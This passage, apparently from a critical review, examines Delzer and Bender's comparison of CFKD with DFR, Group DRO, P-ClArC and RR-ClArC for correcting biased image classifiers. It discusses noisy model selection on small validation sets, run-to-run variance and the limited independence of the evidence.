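Delzer and Bender conducted the broadest comparison of CFKD with other corrections. They tested five methods on nine dataset versions: a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each of four datasets, plus the follicle dataset. Each version except the follicle dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images. For each version, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights, kept the checkpoint with the highest ordinary validation accuracy, and started all five methods from this same biased model.

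CFKD had the highest AGA on six of the nine versions and the second highest on two. On the remaining version, the asymmetric tissue patches, it left AGA unchanged. The table gives averages over the nine versions, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with true group labels.

| Method | Mean AGA | Highest AGA | Mean WGA | Highest WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | – | 22.3% | – |
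| DFR | 68.8% | 1 of 9 | 35.8% | 1 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 0 of 9 | 48.4% | 1 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 0 of 9 | 47.9% | 0 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 2 of 9 | 60.5% | 3 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 6 of 9 | 63.4% | 4 of 9 |

CFKD beats RR-ClArC by 5.1 points on AGA (before rounding) but by only 2.9 points on WGA. A developer who cares mostly about the weakest group therefore has less reason to prefer CFKD, as long as group labels are available for RR-ClArC.

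### Choosing a model on two images

Each method produces many versions of the corrected student. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest AGA on the validation images. In all datasets except the follicles, the validation set had only two images from each minority group, so classifying one of those images differently changes AGA by 12.5 points.

Validation AGA can be misleading when minority groups have only two validation images each. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected tissue classifier misclassified both images in one minority group and correctly classified both in the other. Its validation AGA was therefore 75.0%, but its test AGA was 55.3%.

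Chance alone would often produce errors of this size. If a student is right on half of the minority images and 95% of the others, the standard error of its validation AGA on a symmetric dataset is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\left(2\cdot\frac{0.5\cdot 0.5}{2}+2\cdot\frac{0.95\cdot 0.05}{98}\right)}\approx 12.5\ \text{points}.$$

Feedback accuracy is much less noisy, because it uses all the validation images. With one counterfactual for each of 200 images, its standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.

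The noise does more damage when there are more versions to choose from. A student that is right on half of all minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four in the validation set right. Among 20 such students with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20}\approx 72\%.$$

A good student that correctly classifies 90% of minority images still misclassifies at least one of the four about a third of the time, so a developer would often reject it in favour of a lucky one. Versions from the same search are not fully independent, so the real chance of choosing a lucky one may be lower.

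Delzer and Bender could configure P-ClArC in 156 ways, even before choosing how long to train. There were 13 possible layers, two possible classes for estimating the confounder's direction, two ways of calculating it and three ways of summarising the layer's output. RR-ClArC had more combinations because they also varied the strength and form of its penalty. They tried five values of one setting for Group DRO, and DFR had no extra settings. They suggest that having few settings helped Group DRO give more consistent results.

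The follicle data had more validation images per group, but choosing a version by its validation score was still unreliable. Some versions corrected with RR-ClArC had similar validation scores but quite different test scores, and a few did worse than the uncorrected student. Delzer and Bender found that, with group labels from SpRAy, choosing by validation AGA was about as arbitrary as picking a version at random.

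CFKD did not depend on chance in this way. Its final student was the one with the highest feedback accuracy among up to 20 training lengths, as judged by an oracle trained on balanced data. Part of CFKD's lead may therefore come from choosing the final student better rather than correcting it better. Delzer and Bender could separate the effects of selection and correction by also choosing every method's final version on a large balanced validation set. This would not be realistic, but it would show what each correction can achieve.

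### How much the results vary by chance

Delzer and Bender report no error bars and use only one student per dataset version, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between students. But they ran the four rival methods twice on Squares, once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images in the symmetric version and seven in the asymmetric one, so the two runs had almost the same input. They are the closest the study comes to repeated runs. The table gives AGA in per cent.

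| Method | Symmetric, true labels | Symmetric, SpRAy | Asymmetric, true labels | Asymmetric, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 52.1 | 52.1 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 76.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 90.4 |

The paired results differ by 3.6 points on average and by as much as 9.0. Delzer and Bender attribute most of these differences to chance in training and in choosing the final version. If they are right, a single result has a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, and one method would have to lead another by about 9 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. CFKD leads the next-best method by more than 9 points on only two dataset versions, symmetric Squares (14.9 points) and the symmetric watermarked faces (10.9 points). The 9-point threshold is rough, because Squares is the simplest dataset and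 results may vary more on real photographs.

The overall pattern is stronger than most of the single comparisons. CFKD had a higher AGA than RR-ClArC on seven of the nine versions. 

CFKD's average lead over RR-ClArC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.5 points if the nine versions are treated as independent. The interval should probably be wider, because most versions come in pairs from the same collection and so are not fully independent. The evidence that CFKD improves on the uncorrected student is much stronger, with an average gain of 19.4 points and an increase on eight of the nine versions.

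### How independent the evidence is

Sidney Bender, who wrote the 2025 paper with Ole Delzer and four colleagues, is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD. Their comparison, which they call a reproducibility study, is therefore not independent of CFKD's inventors, and they note that few independent evaluations of the newer methods exist. They re-implemented the rival methods, but their settings for CFKD closely followed the inventors' code. The inventors had already used CFKD on follicles and celebrity faces, so its default settings may have suited these tasks from the start.

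Both papers test the follicles and the symmetric versions of the other four datasets. In these five settings, the AGAs for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical across the papers to one decimal place. RR-ClArC's AGA differs only on Squares, by one point, while DFR's differs on four of the five.

| AGA in per cent | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
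| CFKD, 2025 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| CFKD, 2026 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| DFR, 2025 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| DFR, 2026 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 |

Five exact matches would be extremely unlikely if Delzer and Bender had trained and corrected new students with fresh random numbers. They either reused the earlier results or repeated the computation with the same random numbers. A repeat would confirm that the code gives the same output twice, but not that CFKD works equally well on another attempt. The 2026 study still adds new evidence with its asymmetric versions, WGA values and tests of SpRAy.

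DFR's AGA rose on two datasets and fell on two, with an average change of only 0.2 points, so nothing suggests that the team weakened a competing method. But shifts of up to 9.4 points confirm that a single figure can be very uncertain.

Sidney Bender co-wrote every paper behind the CFKD results discussed here, and none of these papers reports a replication by another group. The results with SCE, on which the comparisons in 2025 and 2026 depend, come from single runs. The papers include repeated runs of CFKD only with other explainers. With one of these, DiDAE, the share of errors that CFKD eliminated on the tissue patches varied widely over four runs.

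Computing time may be one reason. At about 56 hours of image generation per round, five runs on each of the nine versions would take around 2,500 hours on one processor. DiDAE would need only a few minutes per round on Squares or the faces, so repeated runs there are now practical. Bender and colleagues have published their code and the follicle dataset, so other groups can try repeated runs themselves.
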